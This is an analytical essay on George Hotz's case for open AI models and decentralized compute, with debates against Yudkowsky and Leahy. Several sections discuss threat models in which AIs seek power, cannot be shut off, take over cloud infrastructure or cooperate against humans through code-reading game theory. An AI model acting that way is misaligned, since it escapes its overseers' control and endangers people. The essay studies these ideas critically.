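# George Hotz on Lex Fridman Podcast #387: the case for spreading AI compute and models

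## George Hotz, tiny corp and the dispute over open AI models by June 2023

George Hotz is an American programmer who founded two companies, comma.ai and tiny corp. At the end of June 2023 he made his third appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. According to the podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he argued that the danger from artificial intelligence comes from the people who use it, and above all from a few people controlling it. He proposed giving everyone powerful AI and the hardware to run it. The episode drew replies because many writers on AI risk held close to the opposite view, that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous whoever ran it, so wider access would make matters worse. Hotz also had a commercial stake in the question, since tiny corp was taking orders for a home AI computer.

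### Hotz's earlier work

Hotz became known in August 2007 as the first person to carrier-unlock an iPhone, so that it worked on other phone networks. In his first Fridman interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* (episode 31, 2019), he said he opened the phone and forced a signal on one of its memory lines because he did not yet know how to attack software. He traded the phone for a Nissan 350Z and three new iPhones, according to Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a June 2023 interview on a podcast for AI engineers. He then broke into Sony's PlayStation 3 so that it would run any code he chose. Sony sued him, and he responded with a rap song. He later spent five months at Project Zero, a Google team that finds security flaws in other companies' software and publishes them after 90 days, fixed or not.

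His first company, comma.ai, sells a device that mounts on a car's windshield and does part of the driving. Its software, openpilot, is open source, so anyone may read and change the code. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *George Hotz* (episode 132, 2020), Fridman introduced comma.ai as a company that wants to be to Tesla's Autopilot what Android is to iOS. By June 2023 the device cost $1,499, and Hotz estimated that it had about 5,000 daily users. He had also worked briefly at Twitter under Elon Musk, with the title of intern. He advised Musk to simplify the code before adding features, and left convinced that 50 people could run the site.

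Some of the thinking behind the 2023 episode is older than tiny corp. In 2019 Hotz told Fridman that a defender who closes nine out of ten security holes still loses, because the attacker needs only the tenth. In 2020 he contrasted cryptography, where the defender wins, with nuclear weapons, where splitting one warhead into a hundred is much easier than shooting down a hundred. This comparison is usually called the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with using the same technology to defend. A plan to give everyone the same powerful tool depends on AI resembling cryptography, but Hotz's 2019 remark about security holes suggests that the attacker has the advantage.

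### The dispute over open models

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, often measured in operations per second. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run or alter the model without its maker's permission. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

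In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers on request, but copies soon spread online. Hotz and Fridman called LLaMA open source. Hotz had lost $80,000 on Meta shares the year before, and he told Fridman that LLaMA's release made the loss worth it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by contrast did not disclose the size of GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023, citing both competition and safety. Hotz told Fridman that GPT-4 combined eight sets of weights, and gave a figure of 220 billion parameters. The Latent Space podcast, where he gave similar numbers, warned listeners that this part of the discussion was mostly rumor. Hotz accepted that a company may keep its weights secret because they are its product, but he objected to using safety as a reason to hide even the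 number of parameters. He saw a precedent in GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI had issued safety warnings about and that looked laughably weak by 2023. Fridman suggested that OpenAI had used a weak model to practise releasing a strong one. Hotz would say only that this was a charitable interpretation.

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and proposed that the government license the most capable models. Hotz considered this worse than closed weights, because a company that keeps its own model private leaves others free to build theirs, while a licensing rule could bind everyone.

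The strongest case against open release came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligent AI who had appeared on the same podcast on March 30, 2023, in an episode that Fridman (2023), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, subtitled "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization". Yudkowsky's subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. His argument that spring ran roughly as follows:

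- Training rewards a model for predicting what people write. A model can learn to imitate a kind person without being kind, much as an actor can play a part.
- Whatever the model ends up wanting will be a by-product of that training, and nobody knows how to choose it.
- As the system becomes more intelligent it will get better at reshaping the world to suit those wants. For most possible wants, the best arrangement of the world has no humans in it.

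The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI with no malice and no evil owner destroys everything of value while pursuing a trivial goal such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky did not think the models of early 2023 were dangerous in this way, but he thought nobody would solve alignment within a few years. He called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further large training runs. If he was right, publishing weights is a grave mistake, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

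Fridman put this position to Hotz twice, first as the claim that AI will almost surely kill everyone and later as opposition to open source. Hotz agreed with the claim, though perhaps for a different reason. He soon qualified his answer, and he told Latent Space that he did not really believe the claim, although he still saw a decent chance that AI would kill 95% of people. He did not waver in his support for open source, arguing that the paperclip outcome could happen only if one group controlled one model.

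### Why Hotz founded tiny corp

Hotz announced tiny corp on May 24, 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing. He told Latent Space that seeing Altman in front of Congress had convinced him he had to start it. The company already had $5 million in the bank by then, so the hearing probably confirmed a plan that was well under way. In his blog post *the tiny corp raised 5M* (geohot, 2023), he warned that large entities might come to control most of the world's compute, and gave the company's goal as "to commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and commoditizing it means making it available from many interchangeable suppliers at a low price.

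On the podcast, Hotz explained the fear with the example of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers used. He said that if those chips became ten times better than any others, whoever could secure the supply would gain a large advantage, and a government could do so by nationalizing the company. Fridman was doubtful and pointed to AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, and to Google, which designs its own AI chips. Hotz replied that two suppliers were little comfort and that Google preferred to rent out its chips rather than sell them. He disliked cloud computing for the same reason, because the owner of the hardware can cut off a user's access.

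Hotz gave no evidence that any government was considering nationalization. His argument depends mainly on a more general rule, which he called his central thesis about the world, that things that centralize power are bad and things that decentralize it are good. He did not say how likely the Nvidia scenario was, which matters to someone who rejects the rule but not to someone who accepts it.

Hotz was open about his other motives. In *the tiny corp*, an undated pitch to investors, he called himself an accelerationist and argued that cheaper compute means more compute, which brings the future sooner. He also promised investors a lasting "moat" because he expected buyers to pay extra for the hardware that the software's own developers use. That is in tension with making compute a commodity, although anyone can copy the software for free. Hotz joked to Fridman that every attempt to regulate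 AI would raise his sales, just as talk of gun control raises gun sales.

The company's plan began with software. Hotz thought earlier challengers to Nvidia had built decent chips but failed because the software for using them was terrible. Most developers wrote their models in PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, and engineers had to write and tune about 250 small programs to make it run on a new chip. Hotz had started his alternative, tinygrad, in October 2020 to teach himself about neural networks. It breaks every model down into about 25 basic operations, so a chip maker has far less to write. Even matrix multiplication, the main computation in a neural network, becomes a rearrangement of the numbers followed by multiplying and adding.

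In June 2023 this was still mostly a promise. Hotz said tinygrad ran about five times slower than PyTorch on Nvidia chips. It beat a chipmaker's own software only on the Qualcomm phone chip in comma.ai's device, where it was twice as fast.

tiny corp targeted AMD first. AMD's $999 Radeon RX 7900 XTX card could do 123 trillion operations a second (123 teraflops), and Hotz told investors that ten of them offered almost four times the compute of one Nvidia A100 for slightly less money. They also drew nearly nine times the power. The larger obstacle was AMD's driver, the software that connects the card to the operating system. It crashed the whole computer when Hotz ran AMD's demonstration programs in a loop. He complained publicly and wrote to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, who answered. AMD then sent him an unreleased version of the driver that fixed the crash.

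### The tinybox

The product was the tinybox, a $15,000 computer quiet enough to keep in a living room. Hotz took refundable $100 pre-orders. When he spoke to Fridman, he had not made a final choice of graphics cards but was leaning toward six from AMD, and the figures he gave are rounded totals for those six cards. By the end of 2025, the company was selling about $2 million of computers a year, according to *Five years of tinygrad* (geohot, 2025).

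| | One AMD card | Six cards | What Hotz told Fridman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 123 teraflops | 738 teraflops | almost a petaflop |
| Memory | 24 GB | 144 GB | over 100 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 TB/s | 5.76 TB/s | over 5 TB/s |
| Power | about 350 W | about 2,100 W | one wall outlet, about 1,500 W |

The last row is inconsistent with the others because six cards at full power would overload the outlet, so Hotz planned to limit their power. He told Latent Space that a graphics card running at half its normal power still gives about 80% of its performance. At that ratio, a tinybox would deliver closer to 590 teraflops than 738.

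Hotz wanted the machine to run the largest LLaMA model as soon as the buyer plugged it in. The model's 65 billion parameters take up 130 GB at two bytes each, which just fits into the machine's 144 GB of memory. Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the computer has to read all the weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. At 5 TB/s, reading 130 GB takes 26 milliseconds, so the box could produce at most about 38 tokens a second for a single user. Hotz promised five to ten, a cautious figure that left a wide margin for inefficient software.

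He also measured compute in people. He put the human brain at about 20 petaflops and called that amount one person, as engineers use horsepower. If a tinybox delivers one petaflop, it is a twentieth of a person, and a whole person costs $300,000. At the exact specification, a person requires 27 boxes and costs about $400,000, and the power limit raises the price to roughly $500,000. That is still half of the $1 million that Hotz had given in May as the going price for 20 petaflops. The unit compares only processing speed. Hotz conceded to Fridman that not all operations are equally useful, and that a network with random weights does nothing of value however fast it runs.

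The tinybox was much weaker at training models than at running them. In his founding post, Hotz wanted everyone to own an AI for "both training and inference" (inference means running a finished model). But he told Latent Space that a single tinybox could train models of up to about 7 billion parameters, roughly a tenth the size of the largest LLaMA. Owners also couldn't easily pool their machines, because training requires the processors to exchange data constantly, and a home internet connection is more than 400 times slower than the links inside the box. This made Hotz pessimistic about training over the internet. A tinybox owner could run the largest LLaMA at home but couldn't have trained it, and would still depend on Meta or another company with a large cluster to release the next one.

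## The argument Hotz made in episode 387

Hotz never laid out his case for spreading AI in one place. Its parts are scattered over three hours of conversation, between questions about Twitter, video games and God. In logical order, with the times at which they come in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, they are:

1. People do the harm. Other humans will use the machine to manipulate you (0:13:33), and the idea that a machine will rebel against its creator is "sci-fi B movie garbage" (1:48:44).
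2. Greater intelligence dominates lesser intelligence, as a farmer dominates chickens (2:50:19).
3. Power goes to bad people, who will get AI under any arrangement short of giving it to everybody (1:49:45).
4. Good people outnumber bad people (1:43:49).
5. AI can defend against AI, for example as a personal filter against propaganda, whereas a nuclear weapon does not defend against a nuclear weapon (1:42:28).

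Hotz concluded that everybody should have AI (1:37:35), and that nobody ends up "paper clipped" if everybody does (1:31:33).

If people do the harm, the concern is who holds AI. A large gap between holders is dangerous because the better-equipped side can dominate the other, and choosing a trustworthy holder doesn't solve this if the wrong people always end up with power. These points argue against concentrating power, but they don't show that wide access is safe. For that, Hotz argued that most people are good, which he supported with a comparison to democracy, and that AI can be used for defense, which he supported with the example of the propaganda filter.

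### What Hotz conceded

Hotz said he would defend the argument that nobody should have AI, just as he respects people who think nobody should have guns. He had no respect for the position that "only the trusted authorities should have access to this" (1:40:55). He therefore compared two futures, one in which a small trusted group has AI and one in which everyone does. AI scared him in both, but much less in the second. He didn't explain why he left out a future without AI. Presumably he thought a ban would fail, since he expected bad people to get AI under any restriction.

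He did not ask every company to publish its weights either, and objected only to secrecy justified by safety (1:39:03). He thought it would be "polite" to publish model architectures and fundamental breakthroughs (1:44:32). But if the companies with the best models may keep them private, "everybody has an AI" means most people have a weaker one than those companies do.

Hotz first agreed that AI will kill everyone, but about three minutes later, by 0:17:10, he had narrowed this to the end of "everything we call society today". He thought killing the whole species would be incredibly hard. He saw wireheading as the most likely way for society to end. The term usually means stimulating the brain's pleasure centers directly, but Hotz used it for machine-made entertainment so absorbing that people forget to eat, or perhaps just stop having children. He expected some people to escape this and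 build an Amish-looking society with strong taboos against technology. He thought the AIs would probably die out, because robots need chips and no robot can carry or copy a chip factory.

Late in the conversation, Hotz added that if AIs built a diverse and complex civilization across the universe, "more power to them, we'll die" (2:38:49). He said it would be "horrific" if they made paperclips and then died out themselves. Hotz therefore judges these two futures differently from anyone who considers human extinction the worst outcome.

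### Misuse and autonomous harm

Writers on AI risk distinguish misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from autonomous harm, which no person intended. Hotz took misuse seriously and dismissed autonomous harm. When Fridman asked about an AI that writes computer viruses, Hotz said it would do so only because a human had told it to. When Fridman described such a program spreading and installing itself, Hotz called this a B-movie plot and gave no further argument. The closest he came was his point about chip factories, but that explains why AIs might not outlast human civilization, and they could do a great deal of damage before it ended.

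He also described how people could lose control of AI without it rebelling. He said nobody at Google has the authority to shut down google.com, because a chief executive who tried would soon lose the job. The same would be true of AI, he said: "There's no turning the AIs off" (1:29:09). If so, a system could keep doing harm that nobody wanted because too many people depended on it or profited from it.

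People who agree that humans are the main danger can still disagree about who should have the technology. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician and retired US Air Force colonel Sotos (2021) shared Hotz's view of the danger. He argued that a superintelligence could harm people only through tools such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons, and that malevolent humans with narrower software will be able to use those tools sooner. But his arithmetic is an argument against wide access. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilization has a median survival time of 231 years. With 30,000 such people, that falls to 23 years. Adding one superintelligence with the same odds to the original 3,000 shortens the time by only 28 days. On this reasoning, a stronger belief that people are the danger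 is a stronger reason to worry about how many of them have the means.

### The exchange about bombs

Fridman pressed this worry for about four minutes, starting at 1:33:36. He asked whether Hotz would publish even a model that could explain how to build a nuclear weapon. Hotz replied, "Have you met humans?" and said that half of AI alignment problems are really human alignment problems. Fridman answered that someone who wants to blow something up today faces a lot of friction, and that a language model would reduce it.

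Hotz denied that there was much friction to reduce. He said that anyone stupid enough to search for how to blow up a building in the neighborhood is not smart enough to build a bomb. He added that people who cannot phrase the question more academically also cannot get the materials, which are somewhat controlled. Fridman suggested that people with money but no know-how might use a model to find a hitman. Hotz compared this to hiring someone on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and said the client would still go to jail. Fridman expected GPT-5 to be better at such things. Hotz replied that anyone serious enough to hire a hitman or build a bomb would also be serious enough to find the information.

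Hotz was right to ask what AI adds to the information an attacker can already get. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes this among the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders. Publishing knowledge gives outsiders less if they would discover it anyway.

His answer deals only with information, though. A model that can plan a project and correct a beginner's mistakes also supplies competence, which Hotz expected foolish attackers to lack. He expected models to become that capable, since he told Fridman they would match and then surpass him as a programmer. He restated the objection fairly, as giving intelligence to people with ill intent who are "not so intelligent". He then stopped arguing that these people would fail and argued instead that the alternative, giving intelligence only to good people, was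 "absolutely horrifying".

The remaining obstacles, controlled materials and prison, both depend on governments. This is consistent with Hotz's politics, since he favored anarchy for information but not in the physical world (2:37:58). Still, it means his plan relies on state control of dangerous materials to make free access to AI tolerable.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Hotz brought up nuclear weapons twice, first to explain why he expected AI to do so much damage. He said nuclear weapons have not killed everyone because they are hard to use tactically. A conqueror wants to rule a population, not "an irradiated pile of rubble". With AI, he said, there is a "little red button" that people will press (0:15:22).

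The second time, Fridman pointed out that a small trusted group already controls nuclear weapons, and Hotz repeated that the weapons are tactically useless. He added that one nuclear weapon does not defend against another "except maybe in some philosophical mind game kind of way", by which he probably meant deterrence, in which the fear of retaliation prevents an attack. Hotz argued that AI was different because it could protect its owner directly. If an intelligence agency sent a thousand or a million bots to change his mind on Twitter, an AI on his own computer could recognize the campaign and remove it, much as an ad blocker removes ads.

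These two uses of the comparison support opposite conclusions. If nuclear weapons have gone unused because they serve few practical aims, people will use a more practical weapon more often, which is a reason to limit how many people have it. Only the claim about defense supports giving it to everyone.

Propaganda is close to the best case for that claim. The target owns the filter and can inspect each message before acting on it, and a message that slips through usually does little damage. The other attacks Hotz mentioned, such as advertising, spam and online outrage, are similar. But a home computer can't filter out a virus released in another city. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the worst case "easy nukes", a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few people bent on destruction make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. The full definition, quoted in *the vulnerable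 world hypothesis by bostrom*, assumes roughly today's limits on policing and global governance. Hotz's distinction between AI and nuclear weapons suggests that he would not hand out such a technology. The disagreement is over whether a sufficiently capable AI would give its users one.

Hotz's time at Project Zero, where he published software flaws, may help explain his confidence. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it holds for AI.

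### When a good majority helps

Hotz reasoned that if only a few people have AI, they may be good or bad, but if everybody has it, the good people who have it will outnumber the bad. That is true if most people are good, but the outcome could still be bad, because one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that *n* people have an AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Over some period each of them attempts one with probability *q*, independently of the others, and defenses stop a share *d* of the attempts. The chance that a given user causes a catastrophe is *q*(1 − *d*). The chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*(1 − *d*))^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

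1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

With a million users and *q* at one in a million, this comes to 63% without defenses, about 10% if defenses stop 9 in 10 attempts, and 1% if they stop 99 in 100.

If a single holder has a 30% chance of being bad, and a bad holder always causes a catastrophe, spreading AI to a million people is safer only if defenses stop more than about 64% of attempts. The table repeats the calculation for more users and for a single holder who is almost certainly bad.

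| Users | Risk with no defense | Risk if 90% of attempts fail | Risk if 99% fail | Defense needed to beat a holder with a 30% chance of being bad | Defense needed if that chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% | 64% | none |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 96.4% | 70% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 99.6% | 97% |

The formula does not include the number of good people, so a good majority makes people safer only if it helps stop attacks. If a billion harmless users joined the first million but did nothing to stop attacks, the risk would stay the same.

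Hotz could reply that 30% is far too generous an estimate for the people who get power. He said he had found 95% of people good and 5% bad in the hacking world, and the reverse in business (1:50:06). With 95% in place of 30%, spreading AI to a million people is safer even without defenses, though a hundred million users would still need defenses that stop 97% of attempts. He admitted that his percentages might reflect his own biases. Despite his distrust of rulers, he also said he would trade the "oligarchy" that runs America for a monarchy under Elon Musk, partly because he expected cheaper electricity (2:22:33).

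The calculation favors Hotz's critics by counting a tyranny and a catastrophe as equally bad, whereas Hotz preferred anarchy to tyranny, saying "anarchy you have a chance". It also favors Hotz, because it treats the powerful holder as gone once AI is widespread. In practice, a bad government would keep its AI when everyone else got one, so some of the old risk would remain alongside the new.

Hotz's appeal to democracy has a related weakness. He said that anyone who believes in democracy obviously believes that good outnumbers bad, but an election counts everyone's judgment, while a person with a powerful tool can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can cause harm even when everybody means well. In its model, each of *N* people can take some action alone and estimates its value with a random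 error. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is as large as the typical error, *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four people makes the mistake is about 50%. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who wrongly expected little harm when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859.

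When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic judgment decides, and it gets further from the truth as the group grows. "The Unilateralist's Curse" calls this effect the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, a standard argument for majority decisions. Under the theorem, the average judgment of a large group tends toward the truth if each member is right more often than not.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support the restraint they propose. This is a fair defense of ordinary invention, where society can usually absorb a mistake, but it is less reassuring about an action that nobody can reverse.

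The outcome then depends on the share of attacks that defenses stop, and wide access to AI does not raise that share by itself. Sotos (2017) explained in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that inventing a defense against an engineered disease is not enough, because someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Computer security has a milder version of the problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that AI can favor defenders only if companies invest in defense, since an attacker who invests anything will beat a defender who invests nothing.

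*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access, an option between "everybody" and "trusted authorities" that gives defenders priority for the capabilities they need. A security firm that protects hundreds of customers, or defenders with few resources of their own, might get a powerful detection model first. This could raise the share of attacks that fail without also arming every attacker. Hotz's question "Who are the trusted authorities?" would still apply, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender.

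### Unequal shares of AI

Hotz used a chicken farm to argue against concentrating AI. He had shown viewers of his stream a picture of a man in a factory farm and asked why the man dominates the chickens. Some said the man was bigger, so he showed them a man among cows. He told Fridman that the man dominates because of his intelligence, not his size. Hotz argued that an organization with all the intelligence would dominate everyone else in the same way. If everyone has it, he said, "we're all the chickens" and "there's no chicken man".

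In this analogy the farmer's power comes from the gap in intelligence, so chickens twice as clever as today's would still live on a farm. Giving everyone some AI removes the farmer only if nobody has vastly more of it than the rest, which is hard to achieve on Hotz's own figures. By his measure, a tinybox offered a twentieth of a person of compute, while comma.ai had two people's worth in its office and was tiny next to Google. Hotz seems to have seen the problem, since he said that how centralized compute becomes would be "the great struggle of the next six years" (2:49:54).

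Hardware is only part of the gap. Fridman suggested that one talented hacker might outdo the intelligence agencies at manipulating people online, and Hotz disagreed. He said he could probably still find flaws in web browsers but couldn't exploit them slowly and steadily over five years. The agencies' advantage was endurance, which a home computer doesn't provide. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, makes the similar point that using a model effectively also requires compute, data, people and established ways of working. Releasing a model can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing what all of them, including attackers, can do.

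Hotz's argument doesn't require perfect equality in compute. An ad blocker works even though advertisers have far more money than its user. If recognizing manipulation is much easier than producing it, a modest AI at home might be enough. But he also told Fridman that a superintelligent agent "will be able to completely manipulate you" (0:13:08), and he imagined a hundred humanities' worth of intelligence generating the content. He did not explain how a filter with a twentieth of a person's compute would block that content.

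### Wireheading as a choice

Even a perfect filter would block only what its owner wanted to block, and wireheading, which Hotz thought was the most obvious route to disaster, works by giving people what they want. He took the idea partly from *Infinite Jest*, David Foster Wallace's novel about a film so enjoyable that its viewers would cut off a finger to see it again. Hotz expected someone to build a version of the film that generates new material endlessly.

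Decentralization would help with part of this. Hotz argued that an AI in a big company's cloud is aligned with the company, while one that runs on your own machine can be aligned with you (2:37:23). If ads don't fund a home AI, there is less reason for it to keep its owner watching. But the owner can still ask it for endless entertainment without any outside manipulation.

Hotz doubted that the market would protect people from this. When he and Fridman discussed a social network that would let users filter out personal attacks, he said it would not win, because "engaging is what wins in a free market" (2:02:38). The same pressure would apply to thousands of independent AI makers competing for customers. Hotz planned to become one of them. He said his third company would sell AI girlfriends, and joked that they would advertise to the customer only some of the time.

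## The August 2023 debates and the replies of AI-risk writers

AI-risk writers answered Hotz most fully in two live debates in August 2023. Early in the month he debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, on the interview show Machine Learning Street Talk. On August 15 he debated Yudkowsky. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June, Hotz had dismissed the idea of a machine turning on people as a film plot, but in August he accepted that some AIs would seek power and argued that other AIs would stop them.

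### The debate with Connor Leahy

Hotz opened by repeating his June position that alignment is a political problem, not a technical one, because an AI that he owned and programmed would be on his side.

Leahy agreed that misuse and concentrated power were serious dangers, and thought a sadist in control of a superintelligence would be worse than a paperclip maximizer. But he doubted that anyone would get a superintelligence that worked for them. Unless someone solved a hard technical problem first, the systems would fight or cooperate among themselves and ignore humans, who would fare like horses after cars arrived. He thought a group of smart people could solve the problem in about ten years, if they did the work before the systems arrived.

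To test Hotz's claim, Leahy asked whether he could, with enough time and money, build a model as good as the largest LLaMA that nobody could jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). Hotz said no, but called this a question of exploitability rather than alignment. A chess program can lose while still working as its owner intends. The distinction is fair, but his home propaganda filter would still be exposed to any stronger AI, and Hotz said that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. He considered alignment impossible if it meant keeping a stronger intelligence under control.

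Leahy then argued that capable systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals. A chess program designed only to win will still value a queen above a pawn, because a queen gives it more options, and most goals are easier to reach with more energy and resources. Hotz replied that humans want power because evolution made them fight for it, and that AI has a different origin. A few minutes later he withdrew the objection. He still did not expect GPT-style models to seek power, but he thought other training methods would produce systems that did, and that people would build them.

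Hotz argued, though, that seeking power does not guarantee getting it. He said that he sought power too, and that people kept telling him no. In his example, an AI a hundred times smarter than everything else could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but it would fail if an equally capable AI were checking Azure's security.

In June, Hotz presented spreading AI mainly as a defense against bad people, which relied on good people outnumbering them. In August he also presented it as a defense against bad machines, which requires the machines to be roughly equal in strength and to obstruct one another. His June remark about paperclips had hinted at this second argument, but he had not yet granted that a machine might pursue power for itself.

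Hotz expected that if some AIs wanted to turn humans into paperclips, others would oppose them, as rival political parties do. Leahy did not see why such disagreement would protect people. He said the AIs would do different random things, none of which would include humans. On this view, people could lose everything even if the AIs never conspired against them, because no AI would have a reason to keep them.

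The two were closer on regulation. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the compute used to train a model, to give researchers a few years to understand the risks. Hotz objected that the world was already at risk from its nuclear arsenals, and that a pause would make a government more likely to end up in sole control of AI. But he agreed that some training runs would be too dangerous. He suggested that no organization should hold 51% of the world's compute, or perhaps even 20%, and said he would support a regulation to prevent it. Somebody would have to count the world's chips and stop the largest buyers, so even Hotz's plan seems to need an authority with considerable power over AI.

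Leahy thought such a cap made sense only if everyone had equally good software. He believed that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to do catastrophic harm if they found the right algorithm, and that open release would give that algorithm to people who wanted to do such harm. He asked which was more likely to kill everyone, a government that seized a powerful AI or a fringe group that wanted machines to replace humanity. Hotz said the government was, but that the fringe group was more likely to kill a large majority. He accepted that open release would arm such people, and compared it to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that terrorists also use, though Signal doesn't help them design a weapon.

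Finally, Leahy asked about a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and nobody could defend against. Hotz said that in such a world everyone would die whatever they did. Leahy thought people might still agree not to build it. Hotz said such an agreement would take an "unbelievable degree of tyranny" and that he would rather die. This part of their disagreement is about what kind of survival is worth having, so evidence about AI cannot settle it.

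### Yudkowsky and the speed of progress

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel moderated Hotz's 90-minute debate with Yudkowsky. Hotz conceded at the start that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he denied that an AI in a data center could suddenly become vastly smarter and kill everyone with microscopic robots. He expected no superintelligence within ten years. He thought the timing mattered because people needed to know when to shut AI down, and because slow progress would give them time to solve alignment.

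The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz put numbers on this. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is a million petaflops) and that all its people had 160,000. At his rate of one doubling every four years, the machines would need about 16 doublings, or some 65 years, to catch up. He expected the economy, which now doubles about every 23 years, to double every two years once machines did the work, and called this "a very human approachable number".

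Yudkowsky answered that the danger came from the gap between AI and people, however slowly it opened. He found the endpoint much easier to predict than the date. He said extra time would help only if somebody used it to solve alignment, and from what he had seen of the people working on it, he did not expect them to succeed. He compared humans to planets and said some AIs would be moons that help them, but others would be suns that work together against them, and no number of planets and moons could beat a sun.

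Hotz thought an AI in search of raw materials would take easier targets first, such as Jupiter. He thought it might come for the Earth in about a thousand years, which he considered a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky said that exponential growth does not work that way, and Hotz's own figures support him. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 × 10^15 kg. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the asteroids and Jupiter's moons together weigh about 1.4 × 10^24 kg, or 30 doublings more. An economy that doubles every two years would reach that mass in 60 years. Even at today's growth rate, it would take only about 700 years. Waste heat and the energy needed to lift planets apart would slow the process, but Hotz cannot assume both two-year doublings and a thousand years of safety.

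### Whether AIs would cooperate against humans

Yudkowsky's argument requires the machines to work together, and Hotz did not believe they would. Humans fight wars against each other, so he saw no reason to expect all the machines to take the same side in a war. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid a costly fight and divide the gains. Late in the debate, Hotz called this the whole crux and framed it as a prisoner's dilemma.

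In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are an example.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each get one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would get 2 by cooperating. In the debate, two AIs would cooperate by keeping a pact to take resources from humans and share them, and one would defect by breaking the pact to take more.

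Hotz wrote in the geohot post that he was 99% sure two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape this result. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", and expected that nobody, including another AI, could prove anything useful about them. He also said that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with.

He was responding to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper studies a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 each, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which game theorists call a program equilibrium. This equilibrium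 is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect.

A sturdier program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each waits for proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they are not:

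1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so *P* is true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
4. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

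FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate. "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem" extends the result to programs that have limited time to search for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies results of this kind in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

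Cooperation is therefore possible in principle, as Hotz had granted for the simple programs in the 2014 paper, but his case is stronger in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analyzing an opponent's code was so fragile that the top finishers did without it. Language models have made such analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code and adapted to it. But smarter agents may not be more cooperative. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also cites a benchmark in which stronger reasoning models defected more readily when they played only once.

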